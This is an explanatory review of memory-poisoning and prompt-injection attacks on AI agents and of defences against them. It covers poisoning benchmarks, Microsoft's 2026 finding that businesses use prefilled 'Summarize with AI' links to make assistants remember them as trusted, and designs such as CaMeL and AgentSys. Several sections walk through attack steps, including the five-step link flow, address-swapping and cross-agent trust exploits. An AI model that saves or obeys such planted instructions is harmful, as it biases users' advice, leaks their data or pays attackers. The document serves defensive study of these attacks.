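### Longer histories and fuller memories

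In the mixed trajectories, the payload mostly affected tasks in its own field. A-MEM's agent carried out the attacker's goal in 22.3% of tasks in that field and 3.5% of other tasks. The effect faded over time in four of the systems. In Letta, the rate stayed at about 15% even after more than 30 sessions, which is consistent with its core memory being included in every context.

The next test started with a memory that already held about 50 ordinary conversations. The table shows results for the same mixed tasks starting from an empty memory (before the arrow) and from this one (after the arrow).

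| Memory system | Retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Trajectories affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% → 38.0% | 8.2% → 4.7% | 46.8% → 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% → 5.3% | 2.7% → 1.5% | 25.0% → 12.9% |
| Letta | 55.7% → 7.9% | 14.3% → 0% | 37.9% → 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% → 19.4% | 6.4% → 2.6% | 32.3% → 21.8% |
| Memora | 74.4% → 44.2% | 8.4% → 5.3% | 60.5% → 45.2% |

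The systems stored the payload about as often as before, but it now had to compete with many more entries for retrieval. Letta's results changed most. The researchers think its existing memories influenced what it promoted to core memory, so the payload rarely got in.

Memora's two results seem to conflict, since the payload affected only 5.3% of tasks but 45.2% of trajectories. The researchers ran each of the 31 trajectories with four different goals, making 124 runs with about 21 later tasks each, or roughly 2,600 tasks. The affected tasks numbered about

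0.053 × 2,600 ≈ 138

and they fell in 56 of the 124 runs, about two or three in each. Most tasks went normally, but nearly half of the runs included at least one that did not. If the goal is a bank transfer, the second figure matters more to the account's owner.

These results may understate the risk to a long-standing user, because the optimising model began every practice run with an empty memory, and an attacker who practised on a full one might do better. When the researchers planted the payload halfway through a single-field trajectory, the share of later tasks affected fell from 46.3% to 6.7% in Letta but rose from 21.0% to 25.0% in Mem0.

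### Checks when the agent writes a memory

MemoryDojo tested no defences. A direct one is to examine each note before the agent saves it. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested such filters on 1,227 cases, which they divided into three levels:

- Single: one note contains the whole falsehood, such as a wrong address for a company's server.
- Combined: several notes look harmless separately. One mentions a new server, another calls it faster, and a third gives its address, which belongs to the attacker.
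- Dormant: one note has no effect until a certain task comes up, such as the monthly financial report.

The table shows how often the agent gave the attacker's intended response, averaged over ten models.

| Defence | Single | Combined | Dormant | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% |
| Check that a new note is consistent with existing memory | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% |
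| Language model judges each new note | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 17.8% |
| Filter for unusual notes | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% | 43.4% |
| Several defences together | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% |

Gao and colleagues describe the combined and dormant cases as a structural blind spot, since a filter sees one note at the time of writing and the harm appears only later or together with other notes. To measure this, they removed notes from the context and checked how far the response changed. If r is the response with all the retrieved notes and r_(−i) is the response without note i, the effect of that note is

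Δ_i = d(r, r_(−i))

where d measures the difference between two responses. For a pair of notes, the interaction is

Ω_ij = Δ_i + Δ_j − d(r, r_(−ij))

Suppose d is 1 when the response changes and 0 when it does not, and an attack needs both notes. Removing either note stops the attack, so Δ_i and Δ_j are both 1. Removing both also changes the response by 1, so Ω_ij = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the notes' separate effects added up, Ω_ij would be 0. Ω_ij averaged 0.176 in the combined cases, which suggests that the harm depended partly on the combination.

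"Blind spot" overstates the weakness shown in the table, because the consistency check still cut the success of dormant attacks by almost two thirds, compared with nearly nine tenths for single notes. The test cases were fixed in advance, so the results do not show what an attacker could do by adapting to a particular filter.

The results also depend on the attack. In *MemForm* (2026), three types of attack on how an agent forms its memories still succeeded more than 60% of the time when a language model judged new memories. One of them succeeded slightly more often with the judge (69.9%) than without it (68.9%).

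Rule-based filters have a narrower use. OWASP's Agent Memory Guard searches memory entries for typical injection phrases, leaked passwords and unauthorised changes. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026), it caught 37 of 40 attacks in its developers' test and flagged none of 15 harmless samples. But a plausible false statement contains no injection phrase. Dash and colleagues similarly found defences against prompt injection ineffective against memories that look like ordinary facts.

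Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured how memory defences affect an agent when nobody is attacking. A model that screened new messages blocked 9 of 2,250, all of them harmless. Another check judged each memory again whenever the agent retrieved it. It rejected only 2.2% of memories, but the agent retrieved ten for each question, so the check withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. A reviewer considered only 2 of 50 sampled rejections justified. Accuracy did not fall detectably, although the test used only five conversations and could have missed a loss of a few percentage points.

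### Records of where a memory came from

A provenance label on each memory would let software treat a note from a stranger's email differently from one the user dictated, but the label has to survive every later summary. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that Mem0 turned an injected remark about a user named Alice having become an administrator into a dated statement of fact. An agent that relied on this memory granted every request that exceeded Alice's real access rights. Marking the memory "unverified" prevented only some of these errors. The paper recommends keeping the original wording so that a claim remains recognisable as a claim.

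*SMSR* (2026) offers a mathematical argument for recording a memory's source when the memory is saved. It proves that if a fixed filter uses only the memory's text and the user's question, an attacker with unlimited attempts can always find a harmful text that passes. The proof assumes that a fluent text exists close to any point in the embedding space. Such a filter cannot, for example, distinguish an attacker's note from an identically worded one that a user might have dictated, so it must accept both or reject both. No filter of this kind can guarantee protection against every attack, but it can still stop many attacks in practice.

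How the software uses the label also matters. When Gao and colleagues ranked memories by the reliability of their source, the overall attack success rate fell only from 62.6% to 52.4%. The rate for combined attacks fell from 51.7% to 17.0%, perhaps because losing one of the necessary notes is enough to stop them, but dormant attacks still succeeded 71.8% of the time. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore proposes a stricter method, in which software keeps the source attached to each memory and checks it again before a risky action.

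### Asking the user

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) instructs the agent to save a memory only when the user asks for it in their own typed message. This rule would block most of the attacks described so far, but also the useful notes that many assistants save without being asked. The model may also fail to follow the instruction when planted text imitates the user.

Software can enforce a similar rule by holding new memories until the user approves them. The security company Forcepoint proposes this for memories with a high risk score, according to ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?*. The article reports no measurements of how well it works. Each approval request would have to show the memory's exact text and source, and someone who sees such requests every day may approve them without reading.

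The software must also store the approval somewhere the attacker can't write. One of the simpler gates in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* looks for words of confirmation in the memory's own text, which an attacker may have written.

### Expiry

A memory system can delete entries that have gone unused. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that gives each memory a weight, which falls with the time t since the system last retrieved it. In its usual form, this function is

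w(t) = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

where η sets how quickly the weight falls and κ sets the shape of the curve. The system removes a memory when w drops below a chosen threshold. With η = 30 days, κ = 1 and a threshold of 0.1, a memory expires after about 69 days without use.

The method is meant for outdated facts and is weak against attackers. Each retrieval restarts a memory's expiry timer, so a payload that is retrieved often enough never expires, while a valid preference that the user rarely needs may disappear. Counting expiry from the day a memory was written would ensure that payloads expire, but it would also delete more valid preferences.

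There is some evidence that selective retention helps. In *Weighted Memory Tree* (2026), the developers compared several versions of their own memory system in 100 scenarios with 409 poisoned entries. The version that kept its entire history available had the highest attack success rate. A version that organised its memories without ranking them by importance kept poison from persisting as well as the full system did, but more attacks succeeded against it.

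Marking an entry as expired may not be enough to stop an agent from using it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five memory systems with an old company policy and its replacement. No system reliably enforced the change. Two returned both policies and always ranked the old one higher, and agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. By default, Mem0 withheld entries marked as expired, but it did not mark the old policy when the change arrived as ordinary text. The old policies were genuine company records, so a provenance check would have passed them.

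### Rollback and repair

The simplest way to undo an attack is to restore a copy of the memory saved before it. This requires knowing when the attack happened, and it erases everything the agent has learned since. If the payload arrived in March and the user notices in June, the agent loses three months of valid memories.

Selective repair means trying to remove only the poisoned content from memory. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MemSecBench*, tested it on 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model, with 310 cases each. The malicious content got into memory in 84.2% of cases. The researchers then asked each agent to repair its memory, but did not point out the false entry. A repair counted as successful only if the agent removed or neutralised the false content and kept every legitimate memory that the case required. Repair succeeded in 56.1% of the poisoned cases.

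*memorywire* (2026), which presents a common format for agent memories, uses a score that also penalises poison that comes back:

score = [2ab / (a + b)] × c

Here *a* is the share of poison removed, *b* is the share of useful memories kept, and *c* measures how well the poison stays away. Doing nothing gives *a* = 0 and wiping the memory gives *b* = 0, so both score 0. On a memory with 30 poisoned entries, the detectors from OWASP's Agent Memory Guard scored 0.036. The paper concludes that recovery depends on provenance records and rollback. Even these failed when one entry held both a malicious instruction and a fact from a trusted source, because removing the instruction also removed the fact. The paper's tool sets such entries aside for a person to review.

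Repair is even harder when an agent has copied the poison into summaries, procedures or another agent's memory. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that a repair must cover everything derived from the poison, and can only be complete for the derived items that someone has found. Another survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), found no long-term study of recovery in a working product and no targets for how quickly a system should recover.

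## Memory planted for marketing: what Microsoft found in 2026

Researchers developed MemGhost to find out what an attacker could do to an assistant's memory. On 10 February 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary businesses were already trying to plant notes in the memories of people's assistants so that the assistants would favour those businesses in later answers. Microsoft named this AI Recommendation Poisoning. The businesses used links, usually behind a website button labelled "Summarize with AI".

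### How a link can write to memory

A web address can carry extra text for the site it opens. Several assistants, including Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok, treat this text as a prompt, so one person can send another a link that opens with a question already filled in. A company can use the same feature to promote itself:

1. The company adds a "Summarize with AI" button to an article, or sends the link by email.
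2. A reader clicks. The browser opens the assistant, often in an account where the reader is already logged in, with the company's prompt filled in.
3. The prompt contains a request to summarise the article and a second request to remember the company as a trusted source.
4. The assistant writes the summary. If it also follows the second request, it saves a note.
5. Weeks later, the reader asks for advice on the same subject. The note enters the context, and the answer may favour the company.

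Microsoft demonstrated memory planting with a made-up productivity website. After someone clicked the site's button, an AI assistant's saved memories listed the site as a trusted source for future recommendations.

The reader has a better chance of preventing this if the assistant waits before running the prompt. *AI Recommendation Poisoning*, an August 2026 article by the web-security company Reflectiz, describes a prompt that runs as soon as the reader clicks, with no confirmation. Microsoft also writes that the prompts run automatically, but says the text appears in the assistant's input field. If an assistant only fills in the field, the reader can delete the second request before sending the first. Hovering over the button also shows the address, though few people read a long web address before clicking.

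### What Microsoft counted

Microsoft's researchers looked at AI-related web addresses in email traffic and picked out prompts that tried to influence an assistant's memory for promotion.

| Quantity | Microsoft's figure |
|---|---|
| Observation period | 60 days |
| Distinct prompts | 50 ("over 50" in the summary) |
| Companies | 31 |
| Industries | 14 |
| Links examined | Not given |
| Clicks | Not given |
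| Memories changed | Not given |
| Recommendations changed | Not given |

The industries included finance, health, law, software, marketing and food. Microsoft found attempts on several assistants but did not give a count for each. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. One prompt promoted a web address that people could easily confuse with a well-known site. Most of the published examples only described the company as a trusted or expert source, but the most aggressive prompts contained a full sales pitch for the assistant to remember.

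Microsoft reports that every prompt included a command such as "remember". This is partly because the researchers were looking for prompts aimed at memory. The finding does not show that most "Summarize with AI" buttons contain such a command, and Reflectiz found that most of the prefilled links it saw were harmless.

The count could understate how common the practice is, because it comes from email and would miss a website button whose link nobody had emailed. It also doesn't show how many emails contained each prompt or how many people received it.

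For a link to change a recommendation, several things have to happen:

P(changed answer) = P(click) × P(note saved) × P(relevant question) × P(note changes the answer)

where each step assumes that the ones before it have happened. Microsoft published no figure for any of these terms. It reports only that the effect varied between assistants and over time. It does offer customers a search that lists the employees who clicked such links, but it gives no totals of its own.

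Suppose 100,000 people read an article and 1% of them click the button. If half of their assistants save the note, a tenth of those readers later ask a relevant question, and the note changes half of the answers, then

100,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 25

people get a different answer. These rates are invented, but they show why a count of prompts cannot reveal how many people the practice affected.

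Some coverage overstated Microsoft's findings. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026) said the method had worked against Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok, although Microsoft had reported only attempts. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), referred to over 50 companies instead of 50 prompts.

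The last term in the formula could work against the company. In *The Injection Paradox* (2026), researchers gave models 40 documents about wireless earbuds and asked for two recommendations. One document explicitly instructed the model to recommend a certain product. The paper reports that such an instruction can make safety-trained models less likely to recommend the brand. The instruction was in retrieved text and was much blunter than most of the prompts Microsoft found, so a short note in memory may have a different effect.

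### Where the method came from

The method began as marketing advice. Yesilyurt (2025), a marketer, proposed it in June 2025 in *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack* as a response to falling traffic from Google. He named it CiteMET, for "Cited, Memorable, Effective, Trackable", and compared it to building an email list. In his sample links, he asked assistants to summarise an article on his site and remember the site as an authority on AI and search. He also suggested that online shops run a campaign before Black Friday, so that customers' assistants would already have the brand in memory when the sales began.

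Yesilyurt published screenshots of traffic from ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity as proof that the method worked. The screenshots include no comparison, so they cannot show how much of the traffic came from saved memories. He expected few readers to click the buttons at first.

The tools for making these links are free. Microsoft names CiteMET, a package of ready-made code for websites. Its report also listed Yesilyurt's link generator in March 2026, but Microsoft had removed the mention by September without giving a reason. Plugins for the website software WordPress add the buttons without any programming.

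Berry (2025), in *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons*, makes the case for the package, which his company maintains. He advises against commands to ignore earlier instructions, because AI platforms detect them. He also suggests that planted text could have effects beyond one user's memory. If enough users discuss a brand and a provider trains future models on their conversations, those models might learn about the brand. Berry offers no evidence that this has happened, and it would depend on which conversations the provider kept and how it filtered them.

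### Between direct and indirect injection

A prefilled link falls between direct and indirect prompt injection, because the company writes the instruction and the user sends it.

In the formula for the context, c = s + h + r + u, an instruction on a web page is part of r, the fetched material, while a prefilled prompt is part of u, the user's request. Models usually give the user's request more weight than text on a page, so the company's words have more influence in a prefilled prompt than they would in the article itself. Reflectiz notes that defences aimed at retrieved text do not cover prefilled prompts. A rule that lets an assistant save a memory only when the user asks for it could also fail, because the request seems to come from the user. The application takes the prompt from a web address, so it can distinguish a prefilled prompt from a typed one, but the model lacks this information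 unless the application passes it on.

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, classify prompt injections by nine properties. They exclude the user's direct instructions from indirect injection, but they also argue that whether an instruction is an injection depends on the user's intention. If a document says to send a report somewhere, an agent should do so when the user has asked it to carry out the document's instructions, but not when the user wants a summary. A prefilled prompt looks like an ordinary user request under the first rule, but its request to remember the company is an injection under the second, because the user agreed only to a summary.

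The effect is easier to classify. Microsoft uses the memory form of MITRE's AI Agent Context Poisoning, along with MITRE's entries for prompt injection and malicious links. In the March version of its report, it contrasted memory poisoning with model poisoning. Once the assistant has saved the note, it matters little whether the request came from a link, an email or a page. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues note that limits on untrusted text do not fully protect an agent from such a note, because it can return in a later session as trusted guidance. They therefore call for controls on what enters memory and how the agent reuses it.

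*MEMORY Wins All* (2026) sorts memory attacks by who writes the entry and by how the biased claim and the instruction to save it each reach the writer. With a marketing link, the assistant writes the entry, and a single prompt delivers both the claim and the instruction.

### Attack or aggressive marketing

Microsoft calls the practice an attack because the button hides a request that the reader did not make and whose effects may last. It compares the notes to adware, software that keeps showing advertisements on a person's computer without clear consent. The possible harm also depends on the subject. In Microsoft's hypothetical examples, a finance chief commits millions to a cloud provider that an assistant was told to favour, and a parent's assistant leaves out the risks of a children's game. Several of the real prompts promoted health or financial websites.

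Microsoft also warns that if an assistant has saved a website as authoritative, it might give more weight to a stranger's malicious comment there. Microsoft reports no example of this.

Marketers defend the buttons as useful. Berry argues that they give the reader a summary or an analysis, while an ordinary share button only passes a link to other people. Yesilyurt regards the method as the next stage of search-engine optimisation (SEO), the practice of adapting web pages to rank higher in search results. In his view, every website that a search engine indexes already feeds language models, and the buttons let its owner influence how the models present it. The prompts also name the company they promote and don't break into any system.

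This defence justifies the request for a summary better than the request to remember the company, because the reader would get the same summary without the second request. A button labelled "Summarize this and remember us as a trusted source" would answer most of the objection about consent, but it would probably attract fewer clicks.

Reflectiz makes a similar distinction. It treats a leading question in a prefilled prompt as aggressive marketing, because it shapes one answer, and a hidden instruction to save something as poisoning, because it may shape many. Its article describes two companies whose live websites contained such instructions. One sold software for managing users' consent, and its summary buttons told assistants to mark the site as a source of expertise for later. The other sold web security and put "ask AI" buttons on pages comparing it with competitors. Its Grok button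 told the assistant to save the company's site as a trusted source and to base the summary only on the company's own page, so a customer looking for a second opinion would not have received one.

A link that doesn't ask the assistant to remember anything could still have some lasting effect if the assistant also searches past conversations. Berry notes that a summary leaves the brand's name in the chat history, where the assistant might find it when answering a later question.

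The comparison with search engines is also imperfect. Microsoft's table on "SEO poisoning" lists ordinary techniques such as links and social media posts, but its example is Gootloader, a malware campaign. Website owners have used many methods between these extremes, and search engines have had to decide which ones to penalise. A search engine can also correct a manipulated ranking for everyone at once, but a planted note is stored in one person's account, where other people cannot see its effect, and each user may have to remove it separately.

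### Responses later in 2026

Reflectiz did not repeat Microsoft's count or report how many websites it had checked. It also did not report testing whether assistants saved the instructions it found. It sells a service that detects such links, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

Google now counts attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in its search engine as spam. Sites that break its spam rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*, Google added this wording on 15 May 2026 to clarify that its existing rules apply to AI answers. The policy could cover links that open Google's AI Mode, one of the products in Yesilyurt's original examples. But it applies only to Google Search, so it does not govern what ChatGPT or Copilot stores in memory.

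Google began enforcing the policy through a spam update in June. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* cites a Cornell Tech preprint in which a single planted comment could change what an AI system recommended. A page's owner may not have written such a comment, so it is hard to decide whom to penalise. A prefilled link in a company's own button is easier to trace because the prompt is in the page's code.

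### What Microsoft changed and what users can delete

Microsoft lists several safeguards in Copilot and its Azure AI services: filters for known injection patterns, separation of the user's instructions from outside content, controls over saved memories, and continuous monitoring. It does not explain whether Copilot treats a prefilled prompt as the user's instruction or as outside content. If Copilot treats it as the user's instruction, separating the two will not stop a malicious prompt.

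Microsoft also says that "in multiple cases" it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. This suggests that some attempts once worked, but Microsoft does not give the number of cases or any test results.

Microsoft published searches that security teams can run on email, Teams messages and click records to find links to AI assistants containing words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite". A match shows that someone sent or clicked a link, but not that an assistant saved a note. The searches would also flag a link with a harmless request to cite sources, and would miss a request in another language.

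Users can check for planted memories themselves. Copilot lists its saved memories under the personalisation settings, where a user can delete single entries or turn the feature off, and ChatGPT has a similar page. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain any suspicious recommendation and clearing its memory from time to time, though this would remove useful notes as well. Reflectiz recommends asking the assistant to list the sources it has saved as trusted. The settings page is the safer check, because a model may leave something out of its answer. Deleting a saved memory may still leave the original conversation in the chat history.

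## Keeping untrusted text from steering actions: CaMeL and other defences

General safeguards like Microsoft's apply whether a payload arrives by email, on a web page or from memory, and they fall into three broad types. Developers can train a model to give less authority to instructions from untrusted sources, screen incoming text with a classifier, or design the surrounding software so that untrusted text can cause only certain actions.

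### Training models to rank instructions by source

To train a model to rank instructions, developers put the user's request and the outside text in separately marked parts of the context. They plant an instruction in the outside text and reward the model for ignoring it. A method called SecAlign does this with pairs of responses. Let c be a context with a planted instruction, y_u a response that does what the user asked, and y_a a response that obeys the planted text. Training then increases

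log p_θ(y_u | c) − log p_θ(y_a | c)

so the model comes to prefer the user's instruction. This changes probabilities, and y_a remains possible. Some cheaper methods leave the weights alone. Spotlighting marks or encodes the outside text so that it stands out, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after it.

Training has made models much more resistant to these attacks, but unevenly. In Anthropic's browser tests, run without safeguards, attacks succeeded far less often against Claude Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8. But in the MemGhost experiments, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside text still saved the false note in about half the cases.

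*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) argues that models become more vulnerable to injection as they get better at following instructions. The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 suggests that developers can avoid this.

### Screening incoming text

An injection classifier is usually a small, separate model that reads a piece of outside text x and gives it a score s(x). The software blocks or cleans the text if

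s(x) > t

where t is a threshold that the developer chooses. Lowering t catches more injections but also removes more harmless text.

Wen and colleagues measured this trade-off on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work, and 629 cases that combine a task with an attack. They ran every defence, including their own system, AgentSys, with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

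| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Spotlighting | 59.9% | 45.4% | 35.2% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 63.2% | 47.5% | 14.7% |
| ProtectAI (classifier) | 40.6% | 24.0% | 6.8% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 43.3% | 16.4% | 0.9% |
| IsolateGPT (system design) | 6.3% | 6.4% | 0% |
| CaMeL (system design) | 30.0% | 33.4% | 0% |
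| AgentSys (system design) | 64.4% | 52.9% | 0.8% |

PIGuard stopped nearly every attack, but with it the agent completed only about a third as many tasks under attack as it did with no defence. An attack success rate means little by itself. With IsolateGPT, for example, the agent completed 6% of its tasks, which gave an attacker few opportunities.

These tests used a standard attack, and Wen and colleagues cite research in which adaptive testing found published defences weaker than first reported.

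### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", leaves the model's weaknesses alone and limits what they can lead to. Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on the dual LLM pattern, which Willison had proposed in 2023, and has four parts:

- A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes the whole plan as a short program before the system opens any outside text.
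- A reading model extracts information from outside text. It has no tools and can only return a value, such as an email address.
- An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and tracks where every value came from.
- Policies, which are rules in ordinary code, allow or deny each tool call.

The planning model never receives the outside text, so an instruction in an email cannot make it add a step to the plan. Outside data can still determine which branch of the plan runs, for instance at an "if" statement, but the planning model writes every branch.

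The interpreter attaches labels called capabilities to each value. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, they record a value's sources and who may read it. If a step computes v from the values v_1 … v_n, the labels combine as follows:

sources(v) = sources(v_1) ∪ … ∪ sources(v_n)

readers(v) = readers(v_1) ∩ … ∩ readers(v_n)

When data is combined, the result keeps a record of every source, and only people allowed to read all the inputs may read it. A summary of a public web page and a private contract is therefore as private as the contract.

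### Sending a file to an address in the meeting notes

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through an example from the CaMeL paper. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's email address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. The planning model could write this program:

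| Step | Result | Sources of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the latest meeting notes | Text of the notes | Notes file |
| 2. Have the reading model extract the document's name | "Budget draft" | Notes file |
| 3. Have the reading model extract Bob's address | bob@example.org | Notes file |
| 4. Fetch the document with that name | The document | User's drive, notes file |
| 5. Email the document to that address | Message sent, if the policy allows it | – |

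Suppose the policy for step 5 requires the user's approval to send a document unless the recipient already has access to it. If Bob has access to the budget draft, the assistant sends the email. Otherwise, it asks the user to approve the email first.

Suppose someone has added to the notes an instruction to send every file on the drive to a stranger. The planning model never reads this instruction. The reading model might try to follow it, but that model has no tools, and the program has no step that sends other files.

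A subtler attacker replaces Bob's address with their own. The dual LLM pattern alone would not stop this, because the plan is still correct and only a value in it has changed. At step 5, CaMeL's interpreter finds that the new address does not belong to a permitted reader and asks the user whether to proceed.

This policy still leaves a gap. If the attacker changes the document's name to that of another file that Bob may read, the value's source and reader satisfy the policy, so the interpreter allows the email and Bob gets the wrong file.

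Willison points out that the separation also benefits privacy. The company that runs the planning model sees only the user's request. The reading model has an easier job, so it could be a small model on the user's own computer.

### The loss of usefulness

In Wen and colleagues' test, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports almost the same result from its own run, in which none of the 629 attacks succeeded and CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Both studies adapted CaMeL's published code to their own test setups, which may have reduced the number of tasks it completed.

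Part of the loss of usefulness comes from planning. An ordinary agent reads a file and then decides what to do, while CaMeL's planning model has to write a program that will work whatever the file contains. A stronger model should do this better. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five models in a version of CaMeL for groups of agents and found that the loss tended to shrink as the models improved.

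CaMeL's policies cause a separate drop in the number of tasks completed, which a better planner may not reverse. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with and without its policies. Turning the policies on roughly halved the number of completed tasks, to 18 of 48, with both models they tried. Many tasks required an action that the policies did not allow.

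Garby and colleagues also show how much of the protection comes from each part of CaMeL. The banking tests pair the 16 tasks with nine attacks, making 144 combinations. In 97, the attack needs an action that a normal plan for the task would never include, such as a payment when the user only wants a summary of recent transactions. Separating the plan from the data should defeat these attacks without any policies.

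The other 47 combinations are harder to defend, because the attacker can misuse an action that the task requires. CaMeL running on one of the models resisted 138 of 141 such attacks without policies and all 141 with them.

Two of the supposedly easy attacks also succeeded when the policies were off. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the planning model wrote a program that selected tools based on the file's contents. The program was fixed in advance, but it still let untrusted text steer the agent's actions, which CaMeL was meant to prevent.

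### What CaMeL costs to run

CaMeL needs more computation because it writes a program, calls a second model and may have to repair errors. Estimates of the extra cost vary:

- In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence, using GPT-4o.
- Wen and colleagues counted 6.09 million tokens for CaMeL on the benchmark and 0.82 million with no defence, or more than seven times as many.

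A few tasks with very high overhead raise a total but barely affect a median, and the two studies used different models. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The model calls for 17 tasks cost $5.40, or about $0.32 per task. Most of this was spent on the planning model, which had to write long programs covering the situations the agent might meet. Adding a check that compares what the agent sees with the underlying structure of the page raised the total to $11.57.

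### What CaMeL cannot stop

CaMeL controls actions but cannot check facts. If a user asks for a summary of a web page that gives the wrong closing time for the library, every step of the plan is legitimate, but the user still gets the wrong time.

The same weakness can cost money. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a bill in a text file and pay it as the file says. If an attacker has replaced the file, the agent pays the attacker. The user has told the agent to trust the file, so any rule about sources that blocks this attack also blocks the task. According to Garby and colleagues, this was one of two successful attacks in the CaMeL paper's evaluation, and Debenedetti and colleagues consider it outside what CaMeL is meant to prevent. The other attack counted as a success only because the agent had quoted hotel reviews containing the text that the benchmark's scoring software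 looked for.

CaMeL also depends on people to write good policies, keep them up to date and pay attention to approval requests, as Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge.

The tracking itself can have flaws. Garby and colleagues found ways for a program to leak private information without CaMeL's labels recording the leak. They built a small programming language to close such gaps, and proved a property called noninterference for it. In simplified form, let u be the user's request, d and d′ two versions of the untrusted data, and a the part of the program's behaviour that untrusted data must not influence. Then

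P(a | u, d) = P(a | u, d′)

Under the theorem, changing the untrusted data does not change the probability of any protected action. It does not account for what someone might learn from whether the program finishes. A computer checked the proof, which covers the software that runs the agent.

Randori, the agent they built in this language, completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It completes more tasks partly because its plans can include endorsements, which are explicit exceptions that let the agent act on a particular piece of untrusted data. Both successful attacks used an endorsement in the bill-paying case. Without endorsements the attack failed, but Randori could no longer do the task.

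### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each policy only when the program reaches the action it governs, so a long task may fail at its last step. Its policies also cannot easily express requirements about the whole task, such as that the agent must close every support ticket it opens.

Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program starts. Their software turns the plan into a map of every order in which its steps could run, then tests this map against rules such as

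AG(call_send_direct_msg → recipient_trusted)

AG means "at every point on every possible path", so the rule requires a trusted recipient whenever the plan sends a direct message. For example, a plan might read a Slack channel, extract Bob's address and send him the time of a meeting. The address comes from the reading model, which has the lowest level of trust, so the plan fails the check before the agent reads any messages. The software then shows the planning model the path that broke the rule and asks for a new plan. The check avoids starting a run that would fail, but a rule this strict also rejects a harmless plan like this one.

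### Several agents working together

Companies increasingly use agents that delegate tasks to other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee does not automatically cover a group of agents, even if every agent uses CaMeL. Each agent treats the agent that calls it as its user, so data that one agent considers untrusted can reach the next as a trusted request. They demonstrated an attack that exploited this trust to send job applicants' details to an outsider.

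The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately and keeps the labels attached. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The small difference between the last two figures suggests that few of the benchmark's attacks exploited the gap. The gap matters more against an attacker who knows about it.

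### AgentSys and an agent's working memory

AgentSys is designed to keep more of an ordinary agent's flexibility. It protects the context that builds up during one task, rather than the saved notes that MemGhost attacked. Tool results normally stay in that context, which gives early payloads an advantage. In undefended tasks with four tool calls, Wen and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the payload arrived with the first result, 15.4% with the second, 5.9% with the third and never with the fourth.

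In AgentSys, before the main agent calls a tool, it specifies the information it needs, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker agent reads the tool's result and returns only those fields. The main agent discards the worker's context and decides what to do next. It can therefore change its plan after seeing some of the data, which CaMeL's planning model cannot do.

Workers may also use tools. Before a worker does something with outside effects, such as sending a message, another model compares the action with the user's request. That model does not see the tool's raw output. If it rejects the action, AgentSys removes anything that looks like an instruction from the text and the worker tries again.

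Attacks on AgentSys succeeded 0.78% of the time on AgentDojo and 4.25% on a second benchmark, ASB. AgentSys completed 64.4% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 63.5% for the undefended agent. The difference is less than one of the 97 tasks, so it doesn't show that AgentSys improves an agent's work. AgentSys used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent, but roughly half as many as CaMeL.

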